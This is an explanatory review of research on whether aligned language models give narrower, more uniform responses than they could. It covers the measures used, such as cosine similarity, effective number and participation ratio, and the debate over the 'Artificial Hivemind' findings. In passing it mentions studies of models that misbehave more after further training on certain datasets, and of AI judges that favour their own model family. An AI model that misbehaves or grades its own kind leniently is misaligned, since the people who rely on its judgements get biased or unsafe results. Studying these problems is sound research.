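# Behavioural compression in aligned language models and its link to preference aggregation

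## What is being claimed about the responses of aligned models?

A language model is a program that generates a response to a prompt one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the response is complete. The same prompt can therefore produce a different response each time, so a model can be described as a probability distribution over responses, with a separate distribution for each prompt. For example, when asked for a metaphor about time, a model might use a river in 60% of runs, a thief in 10%, and various rarer ideas in the rest.

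Behavioural compression is an umbrella term for the suspicion that aligned models' responses vary less than they could. Companies train chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude to give responses that people prefer, and several groups of researchers have reported that models trained this way repeat themselves, resemble one another, or differ in only a few ways. One proposed reason is that a step in the training reduces many people's conflicting preferences to a single score.

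### From predicting text to answering questions

Developers start from a base model, a network trained only to predict the next token, typically on 5 to 50 trillion tokens of web pages, books and code. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a handbook on the later stages of training, warns that "a base model does not answer you." Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, shows the difference by comparing how two models complete the same unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained further as an assistant, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

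An aligned model is one that developers have trained further to act as a helpful and harmless assistant, whether or not the training succeeds. This training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates demonstrations of good responses to instructions. In the preference-based training that follows, people, or other models standing in for them, compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these judgements to fit a reward model that gives any response a single score. They then adjust the language model towards higher-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The last stage is often reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as a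 mathematics problem with a known answer or code that has to pass tests, so the score doesn't depend on anyone's preferences.

The order of training stages is a convention more than a rule. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces how training recipes have changed. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, used roughly 10,000 demonstrations, then comparisons on 33,000 prompts to fit the reward model, then reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. Tülu 3, in 2024, used about a million demonstrations, about a million preference pairs and some 10,000 checkable prompts. DeepSeek R1, a 2025 reasoning model, did its large training run on checkable tasks early and used reward models for general preferences only in the final stage. Some developers now train a group of specialist models and distil them into one, though Lambert finds that recipes still vary widely.

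A released assistant differs from its base model by all of these stages, so comparing the two can show that later training changed the responses, but not which stage changed them. Much of what is called human feedback now comes from AI systems, as Lambert notes in the lecture. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, has a stage labelled RLHF, but its developers collected no new human judgements for that stage and took every score from an existing open reward model. Developers who use the same reward model push their models towards the same responses, however its makers combined the original judgements.

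### Five claims under one name

The suspicion breaks into five claims, and a person could accept some of them and reject the rest.

1. Narrowing: one model's repeated responses to a prompt vary less than a stated comparison, such as its base model or a group of people.
2. Convergence: different models give similar responses to the same prompt.
3. Low dimensionality: a few underlying axes account for most of the variation in a set of responses or model scores.
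4. Alignment training causes these patterns.
5. Preference aggregation, the combining of many people's judgements into one collective ranking, score or choice, explains the form that the patterns take.

Nobody appears to have proposed all five together under the name "behavioural compression". They come from separate literatures, in which "compression", when it is used, tends to mean something else. The closest match in name is the "Preference-Validity Compression" of *Hidden Consensus* (2026), which concerns feedback data. Participants could accept more than one response to a prompt, and across 321 such judgements they most often accepted several. Keeping only the majority's winner discarded responses that most participants had also found acceptable, and one response lost four-fifths of its acceptances. This finding concerns how much of people's opinions the data keeps, and does not directly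 describe a model's output.

Whether a model's responses count as narrow depends on what they are compared with. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) estimates how many plausible next steps a model has at each point as it writes, and attributes a drop in that number to alignment. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu) compares simulated populations of model "individuals" with real people in two domains with rich human data. No model, aligned or not, reached human-like diversity. Base models are therefore already narrow compared with people, so alignment training cannot account for the whole gap.

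Researchers also disagree about whether less variation means less content. Lake, Choi and Durrett, in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that quality control and the gathering of information into longer responses largely explain the apparent drop in diversity after alignment. For example, a base model might suggest one cheap holiday per response, or drift into an advertisement, while the aligned model lists all the holidays every time. The aligned responses vary less from run to run but leave out only the advertisements. This seems a serious objection to treating every fall in diversity as a loss, though it is weaker when the user wants a single poem or recommendation, because one response cannot then hold all the alternatives.

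Convergence means that different models give similar responses. Liwei Jiang and colleagues, whose work The Decoder describes in *Study warns AI could homogenize human creativity*, distinguish this from repetition within a single model, and found both. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most responses fell into two clusters, one around a river and one around a weaver. How similar two models look can also depend on how much their preferences are averaged before they are compared. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) splits each model's preferences into several internally coherent rankings. Qwen 3.6 35B and GPT-OSS 20B have similar rankings on average, although some of their component rankings disagree. DeepSeek-R1 14B and GPT-OSS 20B have dissimilar average rankings, but some of their component rankings agree.

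Low dimensionality is the least intuitive of the patterns. If a pupil's mark in mathematics were enough to predict their marks in history and French, the results of a whole school would vary along one axis, however far apart the best and worst pupils were. The claim here concerns the dimensionality of responses and scores. The dimensionality of a network's internal representations is a related but separate question. Li, Agrawal and colleagues describe a "compression-seeking" phase in those representations during pretraining, before any alignment training has begun.

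### Three models and three questions

Narrowing, convergence and low dimensionality do not always occur together, as an invented example shows. A user asks models A, B and C three questions, a hundred times each: whether to take a job abroad, whether to lend money to a brother, and whether to go back to university. A model's score on each question is the share of its responses that advise yes.

| Model | Job abroad | Loan to brother | Back to university |
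|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

Here the models converge, but their differences are not low-dimensional. No two models are more than 0.02 apart on any question, which is convergence by any reasonable standard for scores. The small differences that remain point in unrelated directions, with A leaning towards the job, B towards the loan and C towards university. The best single axis accounts for only half of the variation between the models, and a full description takes two axes. Three models can never need more than two, since three points always lie in a plane, which is one reason why a serious test of dimensionality takes many more models.

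| Model | Job abroad | Loan to brother | Back to university |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In this second table, models A and C are 0.8 apart on every question, so a user would get very different advice from them. Yet one number per model, its general readiness to say yes, determines all nine scores. All the variation lies along a single axis, so responses can be low-dimensional without converging.

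Neither table shows any narrowing if the three base models had the same scores as their aligned versions. Narrowing can also occur alone. Suppose the base models all split their advice evenly on each question, but after alignment A always advises taking the job and rejecting the loan and the degree, while B always advises taking only the loan and C only the degree. Each model now gives one fixed answer to each question, so it has narrowed as far as it can. Any two models still disagree on two of the three questions, and describing the differences between all three again takes two axes. Each of the three cases has one pattern and lacks the other two, so no pattern implies another.

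In the first table, convergence means having similar overall habits. A and B divide their advice in almost the same proportions, although a single response from A will contradict a single response from B about half the time. A stricter test compares individual responses, and under that test the patterns are more closely tied. If every response from A is close to every response from B, then any two responses from A must be fairly close to each other, because both are close to the same response from B. This still does not establish narrowing, which means varying less than the base models, because on a question with one obvious answer the base models may have varied just as little.

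### From the patterns to their cause

Chatbots can become similar for many reasons. According to The Decoder, Jiang's team leaves the cause of convergence open and lists shared data pipelines, contamination from synthetic data and overlapping alignment practices as possibilities. To attribute a pattern to alignment training, a researcher has to compare the same models before and after that training, and preferably between its stages.

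Preference aggregation is a more specific possible cause of behavioural compression. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard methods treat annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth. When annotators really disagree, fitting one reward to their judgements settles the disagreement, whether or not the developers intended it to. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point and calls the implicit procedure opaque or flawed. Both papers draw on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. Halpern and colleagues use "compress" to mean that the methods reduce preferences to a number. The further claim that this compresses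 behaviour needs its own evidence.

Narrower responses alone are weak evidence for an effect of preference aggregation, because a model's responses can also narrow when raters agree. Suppose six of ten raters prefer blunt advice and four prefer gentle advice. Under a single reward for everyone, blunt advice scores higher, and a model trained hard enough against that reward will be blunt with nearly everyone, including people like the four. But the model would also have narrowed if all ten raters had preferred blunt advice. Better evidence would be narrowing that varies with how much raters disagree, or that changes when developers combine the same judgements by a different rule.

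The link to low dimensionality is even weaker. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025) finds that, across seven preference datasets, a small number of interpretable features account for most of the signal that black-box models use to predict people's choices. If training moves every model along those features by different amounts, the models might end up differing along a few axes. This conjecture calls for caution because the paper also finds that preferences conflict between datasets. Reddit users favour informality and jokes, whereas HH-RLHF and PRISM annotators mark them down, so models trained on different data could become less alike.

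### Why the answer matters

Someone who wants varied advice gains little from asking the same chatbot again if its answers have narrowed, or from asking a second chatbot if the two have converged. If models differ along only one axis, a user who consults five of them may get five degrees of caution and no new considerations. A study led by the University of Copenhagen found that chatbots expose people to a much narrower range of knowledge than a basic web search, according to the university's summary, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026). Conitzer and colleagues also raise a concern about fairness, since any one answer to a controversial question leaves out relevant considerations, which may count against always giving the same one. They suggest listing a few representative answers in a single response as one way to address this, and on Lake and colleagues' reading, aligned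 models already do something similar.

People who design training need to know which claim is true because each calls for a different fix. A fairer rule for combining preferences would do little to reduce narrowing caused by the demonstrations in supervised fine-tuning, or convergence caused by shared data. If aggregation is the cause, recruiting more raters or a more representative group may not be enough. *Hidden Consensus* argues that a larger sample of feedback improves the estimate of which responses people accept, but a rule that keeps only the winning response still discards the others they accepted.

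## How is compression measured across many models?

Most studies of compression follow the same procedure. Researchers choose prompts and models, sample many responses, turn each response into an embedding, a label or a score, and compute a statistic. They then compare it with a null, the value it would take if the effect were absent. Their choices at each step can make models look more or less alike.

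The metaphors about time come from a much larger study, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The study sampled 50 responses from every model to each of 100 open-ended prompts, which were taken from people's real conversations with chatbots. It used a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9, two settings that control how random the responses are, and several later studies use the same values. At a temperature of 1.0, the model draws tokens with its own probabilities, while lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens. A top-p of 0.9 restricts each draw to the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability.

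Researchers then have to turn the responses into data, using embeddings, labels or scores. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. Labels sort responses into categories, such as river metaphors and thief metaphors. Scores rate each response on a scale, usually with another language model as the judge. Embeddings are easy to compute and need no categories, but a reader can't check them against the text the way they can check labels.

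### How much do the responses vary?

The simplest statistic for embeddings is mean pairwise cosine similarity. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Fifty responses from one model form 1,225 pairs, and a high average over those pairs suggests narrowing. A high average over pairs with one response from each of two models suggests convergence.

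Rao's quadratic entropy, Q, measures dissimilarity instead. For K responses with embeddings y₁ to y_K, it is the average of 1 minus the cosine:

Q = (1/K²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (1 − cos(yᵢ, yⱼ))

The double sum also pairs each response with itself, at a dissimilarity of zero, so converting Q to mean pairwise cosine requires a small correction: mean cosine = 1 − Q × K/(K − 1). With K = 50 responses, a Q of 0.196 corresponds to a mean cosine of 0.8.

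Q's advantage is that it can separate narrowing from convergence. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the evidence of Jiang's team using a method from ecology. The method splits the diversity of a pooled set of responses into the average diversity within each model and the variance between the models' average embeddings. If every model contributes the same number of responses, these two parts add up exactly to the pooled Q.

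If ten models each use the same ten metaphors equally often, all the diversity lies within models, so the models are alike but none is repetitive. If each model instead uses only one of the ten metaphors, and no two models use the same one, all the diversity lies between models. The pooled Q is the same in both cases, so a user cannot tell from it whether to ask the same chatbot again or try a different one.

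Cosine similarity is only a rough guide to whether two responses contain the same idea. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the core idea of each response to 15 prompts, without seeing the embeddings. When one pair of responses shared an idea and another pair did not, the matching pair had the higher cosine similarity about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

When responses are labelled by idea, researchers can count the ideas directly. The effective number of ideas is how many equally common ideas would give the same diversity. It equals the exponential of Shannon entropy, exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is each idea's share of responses. Suppose 80% of responses compare time to a river, 10% to a thief and 10% to a weaver. The entropy is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.639, so the effective number is exp(0.639) ≈ 1.9.

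These three metaphors are therefore about as diverse as two equally common ones. But very different sets of responses can have almost the same effective number. An even split between river and thief, for example, would give exactly 2. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend reading the effective number together with the share of the most common answer, which is 80% for the three metaphors and 50% for the even split.

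The effective number also depends on what counts as an answer. Grouping "tide" and "ocean" with "river" lowers it. Some models list several metaphors when asked for one. Schaeffer and colleagues got an effective number of 6.23 for 750 responses about time when they counted every metaphor listed, and 1.86 for the 617 responses that gave only one. Both figures are valid, but the lower one is more relevant to a user who wants a single metaphor.

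For choices between two options, researchers can measure compression by how often responses agree. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, asked models for advice on more than 2,000 dilemmas, each with two possible actions. If a share s of the responses recommends one action, agreement is the larger of s and 1 − s, so it runs from 50% to 100%. Researchers can measure narrowing by computing agreement over 20 responses from one model, and convergence by computing it over one response from each of ten models.

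In small samples, however, agreement usually exceeds 50% even when nothing favours either action, because exact ties are unlikely. A model that chose by tossing a fair coin would average about 59% agreement over 20 responses, and ten such models giving one response each would average about 62%.

Another option is to count the pairs of models that agree. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) gave 100 moral scenarios to five models, which form ten pairs. All five gave the same verdict on 79 scenarios. On the other 21, an average of 5.4 of the ten pairs agreed. A four-to-one split leaves six agreeing pairs, and a three-to-two split leaves four. Reporting only the average over all 100 scenarios, about nine pairs in ten, would almost entirely hide the disputed cases.

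Branching factor needs neither embeddings nor labels. Yang and colleagues calculate it from the probabilities that a model assigns to tokens:

B = exp(H/N)

Here H is the entropy of the model's distribution over whole responses, and N is their length in tokens. If the model had B equally likely options at each of N steps, it could write B^N different responses. Setting B^N equal to exp(H), the effective number of responses, gives the formula. Yang and colleagues sample 50 responses per prompt. For short responses, they add up the entropy at every step. For long ones, they use the probabilities of the tokens actually drawn, which give nearly the same average per token with much less computation.

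A model with a low branching factor can still produce a huge number of texts. At 1.2 options per step, it has the equivalent of about 80 million equally likely responses of 100 tokens, though they could all be rewordings of one idea. Branching factor therefore measures narrowing in wording more than in content. It cannot measure convergence between models, because two models with the same branching factor may write entirely different things.

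### How many dimensions does the variation have?

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a table of numbers varies most. The first component is the direction with the greatest variance. Each later component is the direction with the greatest remaining variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. A component's eigenvalue, λ, is the variance along it.

Researchers apply PCA to two different kinds of table. In a table of response embeddings, each row is a response and each column is an embedding coordinate, so the components describe how responses to a prompt differ in topic and wording. In a model-by-behaviour table, each row is a model and each column is a behaviour, such as honesty or resistance to manipulation, so the components describe how models differ. A result for one table does not carry over to the other. For example, metaphors written by fifteen models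 could vary along a hundred dimensions, even if the models' advice differs only in how cautious it is.

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) uses a model-by-behaviour table that scores 24 models on 37 behaviours across 904 scenarios. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) uses a table with 104 rows, one for each pairing of eight models with 13 datasets meant to induce misbehaviour, and eight columns for kinds of misbehaviour. Each entry is the change in one kind of misbehaviour after further training the model on the dataset. The dimensionality of this second table describes how models go wrong under training, which may not match how finished assistants differ.

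The participation ratio turns the eigenvalues into an estimate of how many dimensions carry the variation:

participation ratio = (Σλ)²/Σλ²

Suppose that a table of eight behaviours has eigenvalues of 6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. They add up to 8, as they always do when researchers rescale each of eight behaviours to have a variance of 1. The participation ratio is the square of this sum, 64, divided by the sum of the squared eigenvalues, about 36.72, of which the first eigenvalue contributes 36. The result is about 1.74. The ratio can range from 1, when only one eigenvalue is non-zero, to 8, when all eight are equal.

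Squaring the eigenvalues gives the small ones little weight. Effective rank instead applies the effective-number formula to each eigenvalue's share of the total, which gives about 2.8 for the same eight eigenvalues. It therefore helps to check which formula each paper uses before comparing their dimension counts.

Both measures capture how many directions the responses vary in, but not how far they spread. Schaeffer and colleagues collected metaphors on twelve topics and found that each model's metaphors about time were closer together, on average, than those on any other topic. Yet time also had the highest participation ratio within models, because the small differences between metaphors pointed in many directions. A high participation ratio for embeddings therefore does not rule out narrowing.

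PCA also produces two-dimensional plots, which can mislead because they leave out every component after the second. Responses that are far apart in the omitted components can appear at the same spot. The two clusters of time metaphors that Jiang and colleagues describe come from such a plot. Schaeffer and colleagues made similar plots for their twelve topics, using fifteen mostly newer models. The first two components held only 25% to 41% of the variance, and it took 60 to 110 components to reach 90%. However, this long tail of components is weak evidence of diversity, since embeddings of ordinary text generally have one.

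### What should the number be compared with?

Without a null, a mean cosine similarity of 0.8 could mean that models share ideas or only that they answered the same question. Jiang and colleagues report that random pairs of responses scored between 0.1 and 0.2, which they offer as a reference for the scale and not as a matched baseline. Two responses about different subjects will be dissimilar whether or not models converge. Pairs that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor, are a more demanding null because they share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary.

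Schaeffer and colleagues measured both nulls on responses that Jiang's team shared. They identified different ideas in two ways, by clustering the embeddings and by having a language model label the text.

| Pairs of responses | Median cosine | Share of pairs above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | about 0.11 | about 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different clusters | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same prompt, different labelled ideas | 0.70 | 20% |

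A threshold of 0.8 looks strict compared with the first row and fairly lenient compared with the other two. The dispute over the "hivemind" is partly about how much similarity remains after this correction. All the responses in the demanding null come from models, so if models share a style within a topic, that style raises the null too, and the comparison could hide some real convergence.

The usual null for dimensionality comes from shuffling. Domingues and colleagues shuffled the behaviour labels across the rows of their table, which breaks any connection between behaviours. The recalculated participation ratio averaged 7.38 instead of 8, because unrelated columns still correlate a little by chance. For p unrelated behaviours and n models, the expected ratio is roughly p/(1 + (p − 1)/(n − 1)), or about 7.5 for a table of this size.

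This correction matters much more when there are fewer models than behaviours. With 37 behaviours and 24 models, the table can have at most 23 dimensions, and unrelated behaviours would give a participation ratio of only about 14. Comparing 14 with 37 would make pure noise look compressed. A value near 1 or 2 would still be far below this noise baseline, so a strong common axis can still be detected with few models, but weaker axes are hard to establish.

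Shuffling, much like using unrelated prompts, also gives a null that is easy to reject. It assumes that abusive language and discrimination are unrelated, which hardly anyone believes. A participation ratio below the shuffled value shows that the behaviours are related, but not that they share one cause or that the remaining dimensions are unimportant.

Base models are the natural baseline for measuring the effect of alignment training, provided that the researcher compares each aligned model with its own base. The match is never perfect. Yang and colleagues put the prompts for aligned models into the official chat format, so the two kinds of model do not read exactly the same text. Some of a base model's extra variety also comes from drifting off topic. The comparison does not measure how narrow the base model's output already was relative to people's.

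Only answers from people can show whether models are narrower than the human writing they might replace. For example, the river is among the oldest human metaphors for time, so models that favour it may be copying people faithfully. For each of their dilemmas, Taubenfeld and colleagues asked ten people which action was preferable, and they chose ten models for the cross-model comparison to match that number. They use the split in human answers as a diagnostic comparison and do not claim that an assistant should reproduce it.

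It is less clear what human data 20 responses from one model should be compared with. One person asked the same question 20 times would probably repeat themselves, and few would call that a defect. The argument for comparing one model with a whole population is that the model may advise millions of people, as Taubenfeld and colleagues note. Choosing this comparison is a judgement about the model's social role, which statistics cannot settle.

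Good human answers are also becoming hard to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online participants on three prompts, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions and did not use them as a baseline. A researcher who missed this would be comparing models with other models and would wrongly conclude that people are just as repetitive.

### Judges, ceilings and families

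An AI judge can create the pattern it is supposed to measure. Petrova and Burden used one model, Claude Opus 4.5, to score all 37 behaviours. In a test on 50 scenarios, its scores correlated with the average human score at 0.84. But the judge and the human raters agreed much less about which failures had occurred, with a match of only 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines missed failures with false alarms.

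This may not matter much for ranking models, but it seems more serious for counting dimensions, because that analysis depends on honesty and manipulation scores reflecting different things. If a judge's general impression of a response influences every score, behaviours will appear correlated even if they aren't. Petrova and Burden also cite earlier work that found AI judges favour longer responses and responses from their own model family, although Petrova and Burden's check found negligible favouritism towards Claude models.

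Researchers can limit these biases in several ways. Domingues and colleagues checked candidate judges against 425 responses that people had labelled, then used two judges from different companies, neither of which was among the models being tested. Taubenfeld and colleagues asked their judge only which of two actions a response recommended, which left little room for subjective judgement. The judge's answers matched the researchers' own in all 100 cases they reviewed.

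Scores near the maximum cause a different problem. Petrova and Burden report such scores on several behaviours, including refusing harmful requests. When nearly every model gets full marks, the models look alike on that behaviour, though a harder test might separate them. The little variance left comes from a few models or from noise, and rescaling every behaviour to the same variance magnifies it.

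Domingues and colleagues faced a related difficulty, since a model that often misbehaved before the extra training had less room to get worse. They divided each increase by the largest increase possible, so a rise from 70% to 85% counts as 0.5. The adjustment made little difference to their measure of dimensionality, the participation ratio, which was 1.63 with it and 1.67 without it.

Related models are not independent evidence. The 24 models in Petrova and Burden's study come from nine companies, with four each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. All three Anthropic models rank in the top four overall, and the three Mistral models rank in the bottom three. If each company's models resemble one another because they share data and training methods, the sample is closer to nine independent observations than 24, and a difference between two companies can be mistaken for a general pattern across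 models. Taking one model per family, as Taubenfeld and colleagues did in their cross-model comparison, avoids counting the same company several times but makes the sample smaller.

All these measurements also depend on the sampling settings and the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues ran six of their fifteen models without the top-p limit they used for the others, because Anthropic advises against setting temperature and top-p together. Prompt wording had a much larger effect. When they told the same models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the participation ratio of the pooled responses rose from 13.8 to 44.8.

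Taubenfeld and colleagues told models to commit to one action, which suits a study of definite advice but excludes responses that lay out both sides. Another choice in study design is whether to let a model reason before it answers. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* reports that reasoning modestly raised agreement on the disputed scenarios. But the study selected those scenarios because the models disagreed on them without reasoning, so agreement was likely to rise somewhat on any second run.

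## Do different models write the same things?

When people ask chatbots from different companies for a metaphor about time, most responses involve a river. Researchers disagree about how far this example generalises. Jiang and colleagues reported in 2025 that models resemble one another across a wide range of open-ended prompts, which they call the Artificial Hivemind. In September 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the published evidence does not establish this claim, though they do not say that models are diverse. A third study, led by the University of Copenhagen, compares chatbots with a web search on factual claims rather than creative writing.

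### The case for a hivemind

Jiang's team took 37,426 short English messages that users had sent to GPT-4 from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. They then used GPT-4o to sort the messages by whether they had one good answer or many. The 26,070 open-ended ones make up a dataset called Infinity-Chat. More than half are requests for creative writing, such as jokes, slogans and essays, and 15% are requests for ideas. Others are questions like "Is honey magical?"

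The main experiment used 100 of these prompts. Three people judged each one, and the majority considered 89 of them open-ended. In 35% of the judgements, a prompt had more than 20 reasonable answers, and in 19% it had fewer than three. Any writer would repeat themselves on a prompt with only two reasonable answers, so a few of the prompts would produce similar answers whoever responded.

The team tested more than 70 models and reported 25 of them in detail, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and several versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Each of the 25 models answered 100 prompts 50 times, giving 2,500 sets of responses. A model's responses to the same prompt were usually similar, with a mean cosine similarity above 0.8 in 79% of sets and above 0.9 in 44%.

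Responses from different models were only slightly less alike. Across pairs of the 25 models, the average similarity between responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with Qwen-Max and 0.81 with GPT-4o, so even models from different companies and countries gave similar responses. Some models also used the same phrases. When asked to describe a range of slim iPhone cases with bold designs, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page, but this is weaker evidence of convergence because both models come from the same company.

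In another test, Jiang and colleagues pooled all 1,250 responses to a prompt, found the 50 most similar to one another, and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight. If every model had its own distinctive way of answering, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues add that 50 responses drawn at random would come from about 22 of the 25 models, a comparison the original study left out. Eight is about a third of the way from fully distinct models to interchangeable ones, but this is only a rough guide because the 50 most similar responses are not a random draw.

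Changing the wording of a prompt had little effect on how similar the responses were. In a side experiment with 42 models, responses to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.78 between responses to a prompt and responses to its paraphrases. Prompts that allow more answers did not produce much more variety either. Average similarity was 0.80 for prompts that at least one rater thought had over 20 reasonable answers, and 0.84 for the other prompts.

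### The river and the weaver

The study's best-known result is a plot for the topic of time, in which Jiang and colleagues saw a river cluster and a smaller weaver cluster. Schaeffer's team repeated the exercise with 15 mostly newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Before collecting any data, they chose eleven more topics, such as love, food and the Internet.

Since a two-dimensional plot omits most of the variation, Schaeffer and colleagues also searched for clusters in many more dimensions, using three algorithms. One found 22 to 41 clusters per topic, another 6 to 17, and the third 4 to 23. These counts differ too much to reliably show how many ideas there are, but none of the algorithms found just two clusters for any topic.

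Labelling the responses gives a clearer picture than clustering them. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model that was not among the 15, labelled nearly all the responses by what they compared time to. It did the same for 2,150 responses that Jiang's team had shared, which came from 43 open-weight models (models anyone can download and run).

| Time is compared to | 15 newer models, all 750 responses | 15 newer models, the 617 responses with one metaphor | Jiang's 43 models, all 2,150 responses |
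|---|---|---|---|
| River | 80.5% | 85.1% | 90.2% |
| Thief | 16.4% | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Weaver or tapestry | 13.6% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Sculptor | 18.4% | 3.6% | 1.3% |

Some responses contain several metaphors, so the shares in the first and third columns can add up to more than 100%. The weaver does not rank second in any column. One metaphor dominates, and many others appear rarely.

This corrects the original description, but the models still do not look diverse. If two people each got a single metaphor from a random one of the newer models, both would get a river about 72% of the time. The less common metaphors also come largely from a few models. Of the 750 responses, 132 offered a list of metaphors instead of one, all from five models. Three of Google's Gemini models gave lists more than 80% of the time, while the five OpenAI models never did. Of the 37 things that the responses compared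 time to, 26 appeared only in lists. Among the older models, one Qwen model's 50 responses supplied 37% of all the metaphors counted.

Schaeffer and colleagues think the tail matters because it shows that the models can already produce the alternatives, so a better prompt could elicit them. This seems right for the models that list alternatives unprompted, but it is less certain for the others, since the team did not test whether every model has the same tail.

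Time is also an unusually favourable example for the hivemind claim. In a separate exercise, Claude Fable 5 labelled each of 100 responses per topic with one core idea. The most common idea accounted for 72% of responses about change, 68% about time and 63% about the Internet. For the other nine topics, the figure was between 23% and 42%.

The original two-cluster description fits the older models somewhat better than the newer ones. With equal sample sizes, the second and third algorithms found at most three clusters in the older models' time metaphors, but 11 and 14 in the newer models'. The first algorithm found 16 to 18 in the older models' and 31 in the newer models'. Schaeffer's team attributes the low counts to algorithms merging neighbouring clusters. The labels support this explanation, since no other metaphor was nearly as common as the river in the older responses either.

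### How much similarity is left after a stricter comparison?

Jiang's team treats a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a sign of repetition. In their study, 61% of pairs of responses to the same prompt exceeded that threshold, compared with 20% to 32% of the same-prompt pairs with different ideas in the previous section. The rate in Jiang's study is two to three times as high, so Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the effect is real but smaller than it first appeared.

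It is less clear what this remaining effect measures. The 61% comes from the part of Jiang's study about repetition within a single model, and the chart behind it appears to show averages for each prompt, not individual pairs. The pairs with different ideas come from a pool of 43 models. The gap between the two figures is therefore at least as much evidence of narrowing within a model as of convergence between models.

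A comparison with different-idea pairs can show that models often repeat ideas, but not that they do so more than people. Two responses that share an idea tend to be more similar than two that don't, so a set of responses will exceed this null whenever some of its ideas recur. Human responses would exceed it too if several people chose the river.

Similarities between pairs of models measure convergence more directly, but they are less striking. In Jiang's study, responses from the most similar models have an average similarity of 0.82, well above the 0.70 to 0.72 typical of responses with different ideas. The least similar models average 0.71, which is within that range. The comparison is approximate because the figures come from different sets of prompts.

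For the newer models, the average similarity between answers from the same model was 0.805, in line with Jiang's result, so newer models seem no less repetitive by this measure. Schaeffer and colleagues do not report the average similarity between models, but it can be calculated from their other figures. The mean dissimilarity was 0.191 within a model and 0.341 in the pool of all 15. Removing the same-model pairs from the pool leaves a mean dissimilarity of about 0.35 between models, or a cosine similarity of about 0.65. On these prompts, a model's answers are much more similar to each other than to other models' answers. Every pair of Jiang's 25 models had a similarity above 0.65, but those models answered a much wider range of prompts, so the difference doesn't show that models have become less alike.

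Models can also have similar ideas when the cosine between them is low. Differences between the models' average responses account for about 44% of the pooled diversity across the twelve topics. The share is highest for time, at about 52%, even though four in five responses about time mention a river. Much of the difference between models on that topic must come from wording, length and the habit of giving lists. Embeddings can therefore make models look too different as well as too similar, and the labels are better evidence about ideas.

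Jiang and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They acknowledge that embeddings may miss some creative variation, that the contrast between river and weaver may be too simple, and that some convergence is statistically expected. They do not appear to have replied publicly to the re-analysis.

### Can a better prompt restore variety?

The two teams also disagree about the remedy. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p, a sampling method that discards any token much less likely than the most likely one, which allows a higher temperature without producing gibberish. Extreme repetition became less common, but similarity remained high. The 61% figure comes from this test. Jiang and colleagues concluded that developers need to preserve diversity during training, so that users don't have to find the right settings.

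Schaeffer and colleagues reply that we can't conclude much about other methods from one failure. They also doubt that min-p was a fair test. Schaeffer had earlier led a re-analysis of human ratings collected by min-p's inventors, and it found no sign that min-p increases diversity.

They then tried the simpler approach of changing the prompt. They asked for a "creative" metaphor in one version, an original one without clichés in another, and one inspired by an unexpected domain in a third. In the fourth, they told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. In the last, they told it to consider what most language models would write and then do something else. They collected 50 responses from each of the 15 models for every version and topic.

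On average across topics, all five versions increased the diversity of each model's responses and of the pool. The poet prompt worked best, raising the pool's mean dissimilarity from 0.341 to 0.443. It also made responses about a quarter shorter, so longer responses cannot explain the increase.

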